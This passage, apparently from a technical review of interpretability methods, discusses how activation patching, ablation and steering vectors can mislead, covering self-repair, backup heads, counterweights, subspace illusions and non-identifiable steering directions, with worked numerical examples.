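In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small weights on this penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate of the swaps. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty instead of the usual objective cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the swaps succeeded more than 99% of the time with either objective. Directions trained with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in transfer. However, the runs used only three training objectives, so much of the correlation may come from differences between the objectives.

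The penalty needs natural examples with the right combination of properties. These are easy to find for a swap of number between "The key" and "The keys". For a response that is hedged but otherwise identical, they would have to come from rewrites. An ordinary patch of a whole attention head has no direction to train, so the penalty can't help there. The target is also an average, and in the small network above, that average would be a state the network misclassifies. Grant and colleagues say that less divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

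### Compensation after a component is removed

Patching an important component can also have only a small effect, because other components compensate for the change. This is called self-repair, and it was one explanation for the disagreement between attribution and patching in reward models. Rushing and Nanda define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the component's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3.

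Replacing an individual head's activations on ordinary text with activations from unrelated text shows how much the rest of the model compensates for losing that head. This repair was common in later layers but very uneven. For the same head, it could be absent on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair comes from components that normally work against the removed one. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons often behave this way, with different neurons on different prompts. In the name-prediction task, two heads normally lower the score of the predicted name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes to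 them 39% of the repair that occurs after the name movers are removed.

The compensation can occur without complete removal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds it in Pythia-410M when some heads' weights are reduced to 4-bit precision, which leaves the heads active but less accurate. A patch from a matched prompt disturbs the model less than deletion does, but it can set off the same responses.

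### Looking for the backups

A small effect can be misleading, as it is in the name-prediction circuit. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

To find such backups without knowing them in advance, they remove each head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that has already lost the name movers. A head's score is

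$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = E(u \text{ removed after } S) - E(u \text{ removed alone})$$

where $S$ is the set already removed and $E$ measures how much removing head $u$ changes the model's output probabilities. An irrelevant head scores near zero because it does little in either case. A head that matters equally in both cases also scores near zero, which is right, because it isn't a backup.

Each ranking's score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so chance is 0.5. This method scored 0.94, while removing heads from the intact model scored 0.60. The best gradient method that uses only the intact model scored 0.67.

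Two controls strengthen the result. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing those sets first gave a score of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a vision model, using random disturbances that match the ablation in size and position.

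The other control removed the name movers while holding the eight known backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85 instead of 0.28. But freezing the backups also creates an unusual state, because they would not normally give those outputs in a model without name movers.

The experimenter must know which components to remove first, so the method can't find backups for a mechanism nobody has located. It also works less well outside this circuit. In 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of mechanism, its ranking agreed with directly measured repair more often than not, but the average rank agreement across all 12 was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

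### Backup or counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the "backup" response to removing a component is already active in the intact model, rather than starting when the component fails, and that removal only exposes it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the preference for the right answer. They changed those neurons by controlled amounts and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed.

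Their scale is useful for any contrast pair. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the matched one. With midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$, setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 is the ordinary swap. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to 4 is a dose of −1, and setting it to 5, the midpoint, is a dose of 0. Setting the activation to zero looks like deletion, but it is a dose of −5, which would push the neuron five times as far past the midpoint as the swap does, in the direction of "false".

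Between doses of −1 and 1, most contributions followed a straight line, $E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$. Of 81 candidates, 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. For example, a counterweight with $\mathrm{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -2$ (invented values) contributes −1.5 in the intact model, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2.5 after a full swap. Someone who measured only the intact model and the full swap would see the contribution change from negative to positive. They might conclude that the counterweight had switched on to compensate for the damage, when its contribution had changed in proportion to the dose throughout.

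The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5, where the typical error was 9% of the response's range. This supports a smooth response, though other smooth curves could also fit. They chose candidates because they promoted or suppressed words related to truth, and they studied one task with a one-token answer, so 52 to 16 is not an estimate of how common counterweights are in general.

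Ahmad and colleagues believe that this explains self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely to have a single explanation. The name-prediction results fit reasonably well. Seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, all as counterweights, though the other three did not. The backups in Gong and colleagues' experiment were also already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers. The two groups also disagree about the final normalisation step, which accounted for at most 4.5% of the response on the true-or-false task, compared with roughly 30% on ordinary text in Rushing and Nanda's work.

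Preference experiments should use patching in both directions and at more than one dose. Denoising can reveal a component whose backups mask its effect under noising, as in the OR circuit. Intermediate doses can show whether a response grows steadily or starts suddenly. Neither test can assign a fixed share of the preference to each component. For instance, the opposing components in Zhang and colleagues' maps from before and after DPO might oppose the preference less if the components supporting it became weaker.

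### A direction that works through an unused pathway

Patching one direction within an activation can be misleading, even though it seems more precise than patching the whole activation. In *Is this the subspace you are looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a case in which the patched direction combines a part that carries the information but has no effect with a part that has an effect but normally carries no information.

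Two neurons are enough to show it. The first is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every review, and the output is equal to its value. These neurons therefore play no part in how the model normally handles sentiment, which it must do somewhere else. Now patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, from a source state $h_s$ to a target state $h_t$:

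$$h' = h_t + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_t)\big)\,v$$

With a positive source (1, 0) and a negative target (−1, 0), the results are:

| What the experimenter copies | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The first neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second neuron | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

Copying the full activation from one review to the other doesn't change the output, but copying only its component along the diagonal does. The reviews differ only in the first neuron. Copying along the diagonal changes the second neuron by half that difference, and this changes the output.

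Several standard controls would miss this. The patch works on every pair of positive and negative reviews, so it would pass a test on held-out pairs. It also works in reverse, giving −1 when the source is negative and the target positive. The diagonal would outperform random directions, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction barely overlaps with either neuron. A method that learns a direction by rewarding the right output, such as distributed alignment search, could easily learn the diagonal. A plain mean difference would not, because the second neuron never varies, so it contributes nothing to the average.

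Two controls catch this error. One is to patch the whole activation and see whether the effect survives. The other is to measure how far the patched activation is from activations on real reviews, where the second neuron is never 1.

The problem can also arise with neurons that vary. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the output is $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$, and the first two neurons are always equal, so they cancel. One input gives activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and an output of 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and an output of −1. Copying only the second neuron's value from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which changes the output to −1, the same as the second input's. An experimenter would naturally conclude that this neuron carries the decision, although the first neuron cancels its effect on the output for every real input. Copying the first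 two neurons together would leave the output at 1. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, though it could arise if the inputs to the layer vary in only a few directions.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Makelov and colleagues reported cases of the illusion in name prediction and factual recall. In 2024, Wu and colleagues, who include some of the developers of distributed alignment search, replied that the definition of the illusion is too broad. They argued that it also covers explanations most researchers would find sensible, so a test based on it can reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also argued that the reported cases came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

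The arithmetic with two neurons holds either way. Researchers dispute how often trained models contain something like it, and whether dependence on an inactive part of the activation is enough to discredit a direction. A model may spread one piece of information over many neurons, so a useful direction may include parts that later layers ignore.

Patching the whole activation can also mislead. If the source and target differ in two properties, a full patch changes both, and their effects on the output might cancel even if the direction for one property is correct. This is less likely with a well-matched pair, because the two sides should differ in only one property. So if a direction has a strong effect but the full patch has none, the experimenter should distrust the direction first. Even if both have an effect, the direction may affect the output through a different pathway from the one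 the model normally uses.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when a direction works on natural-looking states, others may work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For small changes, adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the output logits by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the logits respond to the activation. If $v_0$ is a vector with $J v_0 = 0$, then

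$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ would also do, which gives infinitely many vectors that point in different directions.

The proof is sound, but $J$ is different for every prompt, and the two vectors are equivalent only where $J v_0$ is zero. The paper therefore needs evidence that real models have directions that have no effect on the output across many prompts. It estimates that about 94% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 87% in Qwen2.5 3B are inactive, but these figures count directions in which activations hardly vary. Such directions can still affect the output. In the example with the two neurons, the second neuron never varied, yet the output depended only on it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect on the output.

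The experiments used mean-difference vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, each computed from 50 contrast pairs. A random vector at right angles to each steering vector was added, and classifiers rated the text. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in ratings was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which the paper treats as negligible. The random vectors had length 1, but the paper doesn't give the lengths of the steering vectors in this test. If the steering vectors were much longer, the random vectors would have been too small to matter.

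A second test avoids that problem by matching the lengths, and compares the logits themselves. These are some of the distances between the logits for the next token:

| Model and trait | No steering to $v$ | $v$ to $v$ + extra vector | $v$ to random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
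| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 |

Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the middle column is always smaller than the last one, but one would expect this from geometry alone. Replacing $v$ with a random vector removes $v$ and adds something else, while the middle column only adds something. If the two changes are at right angles, the last column should be roughly the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two. For formality, this gives 59.9 in Qwen and 135.4 in Llama, close to the measured values.

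The comparison between the first two columns is more informative. In Qwen, the extra vector changed the logits about as much as steering did, so it was far from satisfying $J v_0 = 0$. The classifiers gave similar ratings because they didn't detect the change. This is still a warning against judging a vector by a trait score, but it shows that the score is insensitive, not that the two vectors do the same thing inside the model.

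Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared mean-difference vectors with the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54, yet steering with them produced ratings that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors that both have little effect would also produce similar ratings, so it would help to know how far each one moved the ratings from the unsteered model's.

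The equivalence was weaker in another experiment. For truthfulness and agreeableness, adding the extra vector changed the ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations on ordinary prompts. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so a larger spread should make a given difference look smaller. The larger spread could still make the estimate less reliable, which more prompts would fix.

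There is better evidence for the weaker conclusion that successful steering doesn't identify a unique vector. Braun and colleagues compared ways to build the pairs, and some of the resulting vectors steered in the intended direction on average even though they were nearly perpendicular to each other.

### Different circuits with the same score

Circuits have the same problem. Gong and colleagues tested how well several sets of heads completed the name-prediction circuit. Their completeness score compares how removing the name movers affects the circuit and the whole model, and a score of 0 means the effects match perfectly. They also removed each set along with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the logit difference from removing the known backups.

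| Heads added to the circuit | Completeness gap | Distance from removing the known backups |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with the largest effect after removal | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Heads whose effect grew most | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Random heads | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The previously documented circuit, with its backups, had a gap of 0.30, so two other sets of heads beat it on completeness. On the removal test, the best-scoring set was further from the known backups than random heads were. Anyone who used only the completeness score would have chosen heads that play a different role.

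A method that allows more flexible mappings can pass a test more easily. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear mapping can align any proposed algorithm with a neural network. Distributed alignment search usually allows only linear mappings, so its results are stronger evidence than an alignment found with such a powerful mapping. But the experimenter chooses that restriction, and it may not match how the model stores the information.

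Comparing the candidate with random directions or random sets of heads of the same size, drawn from the same layers, shows whether almost anything would pass. This is a useful minimum standard, but it can't rule out a rival that somebody would have to search for. Held-out pairs help when they differ from the original pairs in topic or format, because two directions that give the same results on questions about cooking may give different results on questions about law. The most useful pairs are those for which two candidate explanations predict different outputs, as in the multiple-choice test where one explanation predicted "B" and the other "Z".
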